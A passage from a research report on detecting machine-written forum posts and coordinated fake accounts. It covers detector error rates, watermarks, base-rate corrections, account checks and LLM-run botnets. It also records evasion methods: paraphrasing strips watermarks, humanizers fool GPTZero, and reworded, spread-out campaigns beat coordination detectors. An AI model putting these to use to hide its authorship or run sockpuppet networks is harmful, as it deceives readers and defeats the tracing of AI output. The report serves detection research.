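| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | Pangram: under 1% in every genre; GPTZero: up to 2.4% | Pangram: up to 2%; GPTZero: up to 7% |
| Epoch AI, plain prompts, 2026 | Pangram and GPTZero: 0 of 495; Originality.ai: 19 of 495 | All three: 1% or less |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author's style, 2026 | Same human texts as above | Pangram: 10%; GPTZero: 11%; Originality.ai: 18% |
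| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts, 2026 | Pangram: 1 of 5,000 | Pangram: 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Desai and colleagues, 2026 | Pangram: 0 of 9,687 | Pangram: about 3% |

Vendors report even lower false-positive rates. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or 1 in 25,000, and quotes 0.51% from its competitor Turnitin. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), which collects such claims, reports that GPTZero advertises 0.08%. Independent tests generally don't contradict Pangram's figure, but most are too small to confirm it. Zero errors in 495 texts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, and Nakajima and Mizuno's single error in 5,000 is compatible with one of 0.11%. However, in a small test by Russell and colleagues, Pangram flagged 3 of 150 human-written articles.

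A false-positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero can return "mixed" for text they classify as part human and part machine. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" verdict counted. When "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

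The range in the last column of the table probably reflects how much human material the model started with. Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno used the same version of Pangram. It caught everything that a model wrote from a prompt of a few words. It missed a tenth of the texts when the model had five passages by a real author to imitate, and often far more when the model was rewording a summary of someone's abstract. The tests covered different genres, and scientific writing was the hardest for every detector that Epoch AI tested. Still, a woman who gives ChatGPT two pages of notes about her husband is closer to the rewording test than to the short prompt, while someone who asks for fifty invented accounts by wives may be closer to the short prompt. A detector may therefore miss many honest people who used a chatbot to write up their notes, as well as forgers who gave it real posts to copy.

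### What happens when a new model comes out

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to control which models each had seen. A detector trained on the model it was judging caught nearly all of that model's rewrites at a 1% false-positive rate. One trained only on OpenAI's earlier models caught 27% of GPT-5's rewrites, and one trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, which uses noticeably different vocabulary. In 18 of the 20 cases, though, the detector trained on older models still caught more than 85%.

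When the researchers ran all 23 of their detectors and flagged any abstract that at least one caught, they missed very few of the machine-written ones, but they also flagged 12% of the human-written ones. A journalist who tries several free detectors until one flags a post is using the same method.

Even two good detectors can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had flagged as AI. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those Pangram flagged AI use and GPTZero did not. The comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

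Humanizers, programs that rewrite machine text to sound human, widen the gap between the detectors. After Jabarian and Imas ran their machine texts through one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages and most of the short ones.

### Watermarks

Developers can also build a watermark into text as the model writes it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the company's version of SynthID, a method from Google DeepMind. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

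As a simplified example, suppose a post contains 20 places where two words would work equally well, and the machine that wrote it always used the word the watermark key selects. In text from any other source, about half the places will match the key, and all 20 will match about once in a million texts. If someone rewrites half of those places in the machine's post, about 15 will still match, but chance alone produces 15 or more matches in about one text in 50. The real loss can be worse because each choice depends on the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the check on the next few. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector finds about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive target, but only 17% once someone changes a quarter of the words.

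SynthID has performed poorly in independent tests. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. The detector also wrongly flagged 5.4% of human-written texts, including a standard typing-test sentence. The paper also cites an earlier test in which detection fell to 23% after translation.

Translation can also add a watermark. If a woman writes her account in Portuguese and asks Claude for an English version, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every English word. When Claude only proofreads a text, it usually chooses too few words for the watermark to be detectable. Anthropic says that a positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

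Anthropic promised a watermark detection service in August, but Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, wrote in November that most people still had no way to test a text. In early October 2026, OpenAI was still preparing to watermark ChatGPT's text, starting in Europe, according to Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*. Neither watermark can help identify machine-written posts from 2025. A missing watermark doesn't show whether a machine wrote a post, since the writer may have used an older model, another company's model, or none. Image watermarks have been more useful, and one exposed a forged badge in the food-delivery hoax.

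### Practised readers, and asking a chatbot

Russell and colleagues paid freelancers to read news and magazine articles and say which ones a machine had written. Four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the machine-written articles but mislabeled about 52% of the human ones. They were confident in their answers but did no better than guessing. The majority vote of five readers who frequently used chatbots for writing was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, some of which a model had paraphrased or humanized.

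Inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought people were more likely than machines to write grammatically. Experienced readers knew which words chatbots overuse, and noticed formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings.

The panel was much more accurate than some of its members. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro and none of the humanized ones. Another wrongly labeled 30% of the human-written articles as AI-generated in one round. A reporter who is sure she can spot ChatGPT may be as unreliable as either of them, and she seldom finds out when she is wrong. The paper also makes no claim about social media posts, which are shorter and have less consistent grammar.

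Asking a chatbot whether a machine wrote a text used to be unreliable. In Russell and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o caught 71% of machine-written articles when asked directly, but only 7% of the humanized ones. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. By November, the method worked in tests by Desai and colleagues. Given one text and a simple prompt, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 human ones, about the same as Pangram. Models with downloadable weights did clearly worse. Three of the researchers had also run the study of human readers, so it would be good for another group to repeat the result.

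A model used to test whether a machine wrote an anonymous witness's post may also be able to identify the witness. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the writers of recent Reddit comments, it gave the right username for 31% of them.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

Autistic people have complained that readers and software mistake their writing for a chatbot's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on 59,947 Reddit posts from autism boards and from general boards with similar personal stories. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism boards and 1.5% of the others. After adjustment for length and style, the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for the autism boards. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

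The gap is small, and this detector's results are a poor guide to how current detectors perform. OpenAI released it in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, a model three years older than ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas tested what seems to be the same detector at the same threshold, and it flagged 95% of their human passages. Such different results suggest that the two teams set it up differently. Chambers and Kelley also had to infer who was autistic from where people posted, and some of the newer posts may have been machine-written. Their finding is a reason to test Pangram and GPTZero on autistic people's writing, but it doesn't show how those products would perform.

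The evidence on people writing in a second language is older but has a clearer explanation. Chambers and Kelley summarise a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that several detectors were more likely to flag non-native English writers. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to use more predictable words, and statistical detectors measure predictability. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its product showed a significant difference only on texts under 300 words, but many Reddit posts are shorter than that. The near-zero rates from Desai and colleagues don't settle the question, because they excluded all non-English text in case some of it was machine-translated.

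Detectors may be least tested on the people most relevant to chatbot harm. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours a day could pick up its phrasing, and so might a relative who has read hundreds of pages of the chat logs. Most of the false-positive rates above come from texts written before ChatGPT, because researchers can be sure that no chatbot helped write them. Those rates can't show how often detectors wrongly flag people who have learned to write like a chatbot. Ibrahim and Zaki found that Reddit posts in 2024–25 looked no more machine-like on average than those of 2021–22, which is somewhat reassuring, but an average over a whole platform could easily hide a few thousand heavy users.

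### The arithmetic for one flagged post

Suppose that 3% of the posts on a board are machine-written. This share, called the base rate, is only an illustration, though La Cava and colleagues, counting cautiously, found peaks of up to 9% on some boards. Suppose also that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 10,000 posts, it flags 270 of the 300 machine-written ones and 97 of the 9,700 human ones. So 74% of the 367 flagged posts are machine-written, and about one in four is entirely human-written.

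With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags about 10 human posts, and 97% of the flagged posts are machine-written. Pangram seems to do at least that well on long, polished English prose. A rate of 1% may be a safer assumption for a 60-word post by someone with shaky English. Jabarian and Imas found that even Pangram flagged about 2% of human customer reviews when the passages were under 50 words.

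| Base rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of flagged posts that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 3% | 90% | 1% | 74% |
| 3% | 90% | 5% | 36% |
| 3% | 20% | 1% | 38% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 1% | 31% |

The fourth row shows roughly what happens when the writer used a model that the detector handles badly, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer. A clean result is then nearly useless too, because 2.4% of the posts that pass are machine-written, barely below the 3% we started with.

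These figures apply to a post picked at random. Most people test a post because it already sounds like ChatGPT. Machine-written posts are more common in that group, but so are posts by people who happen to write like ChatGPT, and detectors are most likely to get those wrong. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### What a flag establishes

A correct flag from a detector is evidence about a post's wording, but it is weak evidence about whether the speaker exists or the story is true. A good detector can flag a real witness's post because they had a chatbot write up their notes or used machine translation on their own account.

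Newer tools try to judge a text's content separately from its prose. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could identify who came up with a text's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation, and who wrote the prose. When a model had written or polished a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as human 99% of the time. This could eventually help distinguish the woman with notes from an operator who asks a chatbot for fifty wives' stories. But the test documents included essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, and nobody has tried the method on testimony. It also can't detect a false story that a person made up without a machine, because the ideas are still human.

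## Estimating how much of a forum is machine-written

Published estimates for Reddit run from about 2% to 13%, so the 3% base rate in the example above is near the low end. The estimates depend mostly on whether researchers counted replies or top-level posts and on how long the texts were. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for a forum about chatbot harm, so anyone judging such a forum has to use an estimate from elsewhere or make their own.

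### Counts from Reddit

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) ran its own detector on posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. It estimated that around 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were machine-written. That estimate is now out of date because the data end before most current models existed.

La Cava and colleagues collected all the comments and posts on 51 large boards from 2022 to 2024. After dropping short texts, they had about 9 million comments. They counted a comment as machine-written only if Fast-DetectGPT gave a probability of at least 99%. The table shows the highest monthly share of machine-written comments on any board of each kind.

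| Kind of board | Highest monthly share of comments | Board and month |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8.5% | r/teenagers, February 2023 |
| Social support | 7.7% | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Information seeking | 6.3% | r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Chit-chat | 3.1% | r/funny, May 2023 |
| Discussion | 1.3% | r/politics, September 2023 |

The highest figure, for r/teenagers, is the least trustworthy. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out. Those comments lacked punctuation and repeated themselves, and La Cava and colleagues attribute them to earlier text generators. A simpler explanation is that teenagers typed the same thing over and over, which a detector that measures predictability will easily misclassify as machine-written.

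Social support is among the categories with the most machine-written text, but the category includes fashion advice and life tips. The team found very little machine-written text on r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth, which are much closer in subject to chatbot harm.

About 2% of active users wrote all the machine-written comments, and those users still wrote most of their comments themselves. The researchers compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of machine-written and human comments from the same board and month. They found no consistent difference in 76 of 102 comparisons, but the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. Ten of those 26 came from r/relationship_advice, where someone might well post about a partner's heavy ChatGPT use. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the machine-written comments were also longer and the researchers didn't adjust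 for that. Still, a reporter who reads such a thread from the top may see more machine-written text than the board's average.

Ibrahim and Zaki averaged the detector's scores for each board, rather than labelling individual posts, and measured how far the average moved between 2021–22 and 2024–25. In their tests, posts by GPT-4o scored about 2.5 points above human posts, so a rise of 0.025 in a board's average would mean that its share of machine-written posts had grown by about one percentage point. They then subtracted the change on hobby boards such as r/knitting, which cancels any constant bias in the detector.

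The study scored 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from 149 communities, ten of which had no posts long enough to use. The machine-written share of posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more on practical advice boards than on hobby boards. On emotional support boards, including r/SuicideWatch and r/GriefSupport, it rose 3 to 5 points more than on hobby boards. The machine-written share of comments showed no extra rise on the advice boards.

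These figures are differences between boards, and Ibrahim and Zaki say they can't give an absolute share of machine-written text. If the hobby boards went from zero to 5%, the support boards would now be at 8% to 10%, but nobody knows the hobby boards' figure. The average score also fell in every group, and furthest on the hobby boards. So the "rise" on support boards is a smaller fall than on the hobby boards, and something other than chatbots might explain part of that difference.

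The newest figures come from companies that sell detectors. Pangram's browser extension scans posts as people scroll past them. In July 2026, the company published results for about a million posts of at least 50 words from users who had agreed to share them. According to PPC Land, 4.4% of the Reddit items were wholly or partly machine-written. The share was 11.6% for top-level posts, while 98.1% of replies were human. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit sample, which lowered the overall share. Among items of the same length, top-level posts were about five times as likely as replies to be machine-written, so length doesn't explain the gap.

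*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that a similar extension from GPTZero flagged about 5% of Reddit posts from July to October 2026. The agreement between the two rival detectors is reassuring, but both companies benefit if the problem looks large, and both samples come from people who chose to install an AI detector. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that such people probably block accounts that post AI text, which would make his figure a lower bound. But people may also install a detector because their feeds are unusually full of AI text.

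### One web page in four

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots taken since 2019 by Common Crawl, a public web archive. The share was 27.5% among the least-linked sites, which include hair salons and dog-walking services, and 11.6% among the most-linked. It was about 6% on university and government sites.

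The 24% includes things like a salon's page that its owner ran through ChatGPT. Such pages have little in common with a stranger's account of a breakdown, so the figure is a poor guide to how much of any forum is machine-written.

Estimates can differ even when two studies use the same archive. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on around one in ten .com pages in its 2026 samples, while Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5%. Pew looked only at English pages and reported the share that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors, corrected for machine-written pages the detectors missed, and also counted edited pages. Pew's figure rises to over a third when it counts only pages published since ChatGPT's release, because older pages can't contain a chatbot's text.

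The next table shows how much an estimate can change when one condition is different. Pangram's figures by length come from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

| What differs | Texts | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Posts or replies | Reddit, Pangram's 2026 sample | 11.6% of top-level posts, 1.9% of replies |
| Length | Reddit, Pangram's 2026 sample | 13% above 250 words, 3% for 50–250 words |
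| Community | Reddit comments, peak months | 8.5% on r/teenagers, 1.3% on r/politics |
| Detector's cutoff | Reddit comments, 2022–24 | Twice as high with a 95% cutoff as with 99% |
| Detector and corrections | .com pages, 2026 | Around 10% (Pew), 29.5% (Visokay and colleagues) |
| Period | All web pages | About 11% in January 2025, 24% in August 2026 |

A long top-level post about a husband's delusions is the kind of Reddit text with the highest machine-written share. For such a post in 2026, 10% is probably a better starting guess than 3%, although the low figures for r/SuicideWatch suggest a lower rate. With a 10% base rate, 91% of the posts flagged by a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would be machine-written, compared with 74% at a 3% base rate. The stories in the spring 2025 thread on r/ChatGPT were replies, so a lower base rate suits them better.

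### Correcting the flagged share

The share of posts that a detector flags differs from the share that machines wrote, because the detector misses some machine-written posts and flags some human ones. If $\pi$ is the true machine-written share, $s$ the sensitivity and $e$ the false-positive rate, the flagged share $f$ is

$$f = s\pi + e(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{f - e}{s - e}$$

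Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which estimates how many scientific papers language models wrote, calls it the Rogan-Gladen adjustment, after the 1978 paper that introduced it.

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 4% of a forum's posts. The true share of machine-written posts is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 3.4%. In a forum of 10,000 posts, the detector flags 400. About 337 posts are machine-written, of which it catches 303 and misses 34. The other 97 flagged posts were written by people.

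The answer is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. This table keeps the flagged share at 4%:

| False-positive rate | True share, 90% sensitivity | True share, 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 3.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 4% | 0% | 0% |

At a false-positive rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 90%, about three-quarters of the 400 flags are mistakes. Raising the false-positive rate to 3.5% halves the estimate of machine-written posts. Above 4%, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction on a different classifier, replaces negative results with zero. A zero means that false positives alone could account for every flag, not that the forum is free of machine-written posts.

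A false-positive rate from a vendor or a benchmark is risky to use. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector, a free model from Pangram, to flag 1% of human texts in benchmark collections. They then ran it on web pages archived before 2022, when hardly any text was machine-written. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The flags clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered many of them.

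To check that these were errors, the researchers ran 20,100 of the old pages through Pangram's commercial detector. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the free model had flagged. If the free model flagged 4% of a forum's posts, someone who trusted the 1% false-positive figure and corrected for the model's sensitivity of about 70% would estimate that about 4% of the posts were machine-written. But if the model made errors at the same 4.5% rate on the forum, the flags would be no evidence of machine writing.

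Small checks can't rule out a false-positive rate of several percent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and found no false positives, but only 50 were Reddit posts. Zero errors in 50 posts is compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 6%.

Sensitivity also needs to be measured carefully. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* assumes that its detectors miss few or no machine-written papers, so its estimates are too low if they miss more than that. Visokay and colleagues left out test texts that resembled their detector's training data, which lowered its measured sensitivity from about 90% to 73%. Keeping those texts would have understated the machine-written share by roughly a fifth.

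### What a study of a harm forum would need

Researchers already use forum posts to study companionship with chatbots and dependence on them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studies teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots using posts from 260 Reddit boards, and *Technically Love* (2026) sorts posts about romance with chatbots by topic. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports that 2.1% of posts in one companionship community described damage to relationships with family and friends, and that 2.3% raised concerns about companies manipulating users emotionally. Because these categories are so small, a machine-written share of 4% could greatly distort one of them if those posts clustered there.

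To estimate how much of a forum is machine-written, researchers could start with the top-level posts of at least 50 words on boards such as r/replika and r/CharacterAI, and count replies separately. They should remove anything the poster is quoting from a chatbot. Members probably share their companion's messages, and a detector would correctly flag that text as machine-written even though the member isn't passing it off as their own.

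The false-positive rate is the hardest part to estimate, because the usual method is to run the detector on posts from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and a board about ChatGPT has no such posts. The researchers could instead use older boards where people wrote about similar troubles. Ibrahim and Zaki's list includes r/relationship_advice, r/BipolarReddit and r/GriefSupport, and posts of similar length from 2021 and 2022 about a partner's or relative's breakdown would be a reasonable match. With 5,000 old posts and a false-positive rate of about 1%, the margin of error on that rate would be around 0.3 percentage points.

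Old posts by the same people would be a better match, since they would reflect each writer's style and fluency in English. But collecting them means tracking individuals across Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to do this because their sample included grief and crisis boards, and someone could have identified the writers.

Neither baseline covers people whose own writing has come to resemble a chatbot's since 2022. The researchers could ask heavy chatbot users to type an account into a form that records keystrokes, then see how often the detector flags what they wrote.

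To estimate the detector's sensitivity, the researchers could have models write posts from the titles of old ones, as Ibrahim and Zaki did. They should also have models write up real people's notes and polish finished drafts, which detectors catch less often. Nobody knows how common each kind of post is, so the researchers should report a range. If the detector flags 4% of posts with a 1% false-positive rate, the machine-written share could be 3.4% or 6.1%, depending on whether its sensitivity is 90% or 50%.

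The researchers should use two detectors that work differently. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's free and commercial models tended to miss the same texts, so agreement between those two adds little evidence. The researchers should also decide in advance whether a "mixed" verdict counts as a flag, given how much counting it as one raised false positives on old admissions essays.

With 5,000 new posts, the estimate of 3.4% would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, not counting uncertainty about sensitivity. That margin assumes the posts are independent, which they may not be if a few accounts write most of the machine text, as La Cava and colleagues found. Repeatedly resampling by account instead of by post would give a more realistic margin.

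The result would still include true accounts that a chatbot wrote up, so it would not measure contamination. The researchers could message a random sample of flagged and unflagged posters and ask how they wrote their posts. People who invented their stories would have little reason to answer truthfully, so the replies would mostly show how many honest posters use a chatbot.

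## Checking accounts and looking for coordination

An account's history can sometimes show whether the speaker is real, which the wording of a post can't. Anyone can read a public profile in a few minutes, and researchers with more data can look for groups of accounts that act together. Both methods work best against operators who post a lot, but someone with a painful story about a chatbot may post it only once.

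### Six checks on one account

Operators of fake accounts have to keep replacing the ones that platforms ban, so a new account deserves some suspicion. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X. X had suspended 97% of them, and the suspended accounts were newer than the rest. The age difference may partly reflect how X detects fakes, in which case the ones it misses tend to be older.

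Honest people post from new accounts too. Reddit users call an account made for one sensitive post a throwaway. A woman whose husband thinks ChatGPT is a god has good reason not to write about it under a name that he, her employer or her children might recognise.

A new account is weaker evidence that a story is invented when many honest posters also use new accounts. Suppose one story in ten on a board is invented, and 80% of those come from accounts less than a month old. On a support board where 40% of honest posters also use new accounts, a story from a new account has an 18% chance of being invented. On a hobby board where only 5% of them do, the chance is 64%. These figures are made up, but a reader can roughly estimate the honest share by checking how often posts about divorce or bereavement on similar boards come from new accounts.

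A long gap in activity may mean that an account has changed hands. Sellers offer accounts they have aged for months, and the owner of an abandoned account is unlikely to notice a thief using it. But people also stop using Reddit for years and come back when something goes wrong at home.

A sudden change of subject can also point to a new owner, but it is a poor clue for this topic because the start of a delusion looks much the same from outside. If a man wrote about gardening for six years and now posts 20 times a day about a conscious chatbot, someone may have bought his account, or he may be the person a reporter is looking for. Contradictions about the poster's life are stronger evidence, such as when someone who called himself a single student last spring now mentions his wife of 20 years. However, some people change details on purpose to avoid being recognised.

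Posting times can reveal that software is running an account. The suspended accounts on Japanese-language X posted on more rigid schedules than those that weren't suspended. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, four accounts wrote 32.4% of 405,707 comments, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats a 12-second gap in their timing as direct evidence of coordination. All-night posting is weaker evidence, since shift workers, insomniacs and people in a manic episode also do it. Five or six posts are too few to show a schedule.

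To check for reused text, a reader can search for a distinctive sentence in quotation marks. If the same story appears under three names, one person may have posted it on several boards from different throwaway accounts, or someone may have copied a popular post to earn karma. In the second case, the earliest copy could still come from a real witness.

A Reddit profile with no visible history is now little reason for suspicion, because in June 2025 Reddit began letting users hide their posts and comments from their profiles, either entirely or by community, as Neowin explained. When someone posts or comments on a board, its moderators can see that person's full profile history for 28 days, according to Stuff (2025). A reporter could ask them during that time whether the account looks normal. PPC Land (2026) reports that moderators have complained of bot farms using the setting to hide, and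 that one moderator proposed allowing it only for accounts at least a year old.

The warning signs aren't independent, so counting them can mislead. An honest person who opens a throwaway account produces several at once, because the account is new, has no history and posts about one subject.

### Machine-written posts under old names

An old account with a long history can also be unreliable. PhysicsForums, a discussion site for science students and enthusiasts, dates from 2001. A copy of one member's profile, ravenprp, archived in 2019, showed 74 posts, including requests for advice on MATLAB books. By 2025 the profile listed 2,891. In the added posts, he described himself variously as a structural engineer, a biologist and a hiring manager at a chemical plant. In one dated 2007, he said he was a language model developed by OpenAI, which was founded in 2015.

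The forum numbers its posts in order, so a post with a recent number and an old date must have entered the database late. Excluding late entries with an ordinary cause, such as a merger with another forum, left an estimated 115,000 machine-written posts under the names of at least 110 users. Someone added them in waves between March 2023 and early 2024. Greg Bernhardt, the site's founder, called the backdated answers an internal test and referred to "test accounts", but ravenprp and others seem to have been real members.

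The posts were mostly answers to old questions, and none of them is known to describe harm from a chatbot. Still, a reader who checked only the age of ravenprp's account and the length of his history would have trusted him. Some posts were dated before he joined and others after his last login, which showed that they weren't genuine. Comparing the profile with an archived copy would also have exposed them. Reddit isn't known to have done anything similar, but a person who buys or steals an old account gets a real history without altering a database.

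### Linking accounts that behave alike

An operator with many accounts usually wants them to push the same message, and this leaves traces that no single profile shows. Researchers list what each account shares, such as links, hashtags or other people's posts, and then connect accounts whose lists overlap. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) set out an influential version of this method. The method doesn't assume that the accounts are automated, and some of the coordinated accounts it found probably weren't.

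It is hard to decide how much overlap between accounts is too much. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024) looked for campaigns on X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 US election. For text, they compared what accounts posted within a day of each other and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. They then classed accounts as coordinated if they ranked in the top 0.5% for connections to other well-connected accounts. A percentage cutoff like this is practical, but it flags some accounts in almost any pool, whether or not they are coordinated.

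Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, instead ask how much overlap chance would produce. They start by counting how often each account used each hashtag, link or reposted tweet, and they give rare items more weight. If $N$ is the number of accounts and $n_j$ the number that used item $j$, the weight is

$$w_j = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

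In a pool of 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that 500 of them used gets a weight of 1.1, and one that 10 of them used gets 4.6. Multiplying each count by its weight gives every account a list of numbers, $x_{aj}$ for account $a$ and item $j$. The similarity of accounts $a$ and $b$ is

$$s_{ab} = \frac{\sum_j x_{aj}\,x_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{aj}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j x_{bj}^2}}$$

The similarity score for two accounts is 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they share no items. An account that used the common hashtag three times and the rare one once scores 0.93 against an account that used each twice, and 0.58 against an account that used only the common hashtag.

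Next, to test whether a pair's similarity could be due to chance, the researchers simulate 100,000 pairs of accounts that are just as active but pick items at random, with popular items coming up more often. The pair's p-value is roughly the share of simulated pairs that are at least as similar as the real one, so a small p-value means that chance rarely produces so much overlap.

In one example, from a Cuban operation on Twitter, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74, so a fixed cutoff of 0.7 would have flagged both. But the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, because very active accounts end up using most of the popular hashtags anyway. Among equally active accounts, the typical similarity from chance alone rises from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to more than 0.9 at 500.

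Finally, the researchers multiply a pair's p-values for hashtags, links and reposts, then multiply the results across all of an account's partners to get the account's score. Accounts with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The scores rank accounts but aren't probabilities, because the p-values depend on one another and the method doesn't correct for the number of tests. A forum with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs, so a cutoff of 0.01 could flag up to about 5,000 pairs even if nobody coordinated.

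Silva and colleagues tested the ranking on nine operations that platforms had attributed to six states. On average, an account from the operation ranked as more suspicious than an ordinary one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method separated one Venezuelan network from ordinary accounts almost perfectly. For one Iranian network the figure was 34%, so ordinary accounts usually ranked as more suspicious than the fake ones.

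The method also requires a lot of activity. An account must have at least ten posts of the relevant kind and share at least ten items that ten or more accounts used. Only 124 of the 699 accounts in the Chinese operation qualified. On a board full of testimony, the method would exclude a woman who wrote once about her husband, whether her story was true or invented.

### Networks run with language models

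Language models removed the easiest clue to coordination, identical text. In 2023, researchers at Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media found more than 1,000 fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites. According to their paper, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the detectors of the day couldn't tell the accounts' text from human writing. But the accounts replied to and retweeted one another, and that pattern exposed them.

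A year later, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University described a network that did not need links between its accounts. *Digital Yard Signs* identified at least 686 accounts on X that had written more than 130,000 posts since early that year. The political posts backed Republican candidates and conservative positions, and in two primaries they attacked one Republican to help another. Every post was a reply to a real user, but the accounts never answered when someone replied to them. Many of their replies were about football, hockey or baseball, probably as camouflage, so a reader who opened one profile would have seen what looked like a sports fan with conservative opinions.

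The operator's mistakes revealed its use of language models. In May 2024 one account introduced itself to a senator as "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". From June, posts included notes from Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, about complying with the user's request. One note said that the tweet didn't mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions". A few posts mentioned saving kittens, which the researchers matched to a prompt that Dolphin's creator had published. A single leaked instruction could be a prank, like the hand-typed "Russian troll" error message of the same year, or an honest user's careless copying. Leaks that fit a known prompt and keep appearing in one network are much stronger evidence.

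Together the posts earned 3,131 likes, about one for every 40 posts. But a typical post got several dozen views, and at 30 views each the total would be nearly four million. Linvill and Warren couldn't say who ran the network, because they thought it too elaborate for a lone enthusiast and its targets too local for a foreign state.

Newer work tests detection against more careful operators. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, collected 1.07 million messages from 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran, then inserted campaigns written by a language model, so they knew which messages were fake. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or close timing failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out or dropped the links. A method that compares meaning across languages still found loud campaigns but missed quiet ones, and it falsely flagged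 some political perspectives more than others.

They also built a simulated Telegram in which language models wrote the channels' messages, and every detector failed there. The simulated background messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so a campaign did not stand out. A support board for partners of people with chatbot delusions has a milder version of the same problem, because its honest members all describe similar events.

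Small campaigns are harder to find than large ones. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, work out how strong the signal must be for a search of every possible group to find $k$ coordinated accounts among $n$:

$$\mu = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/k)}{k-1}}$$

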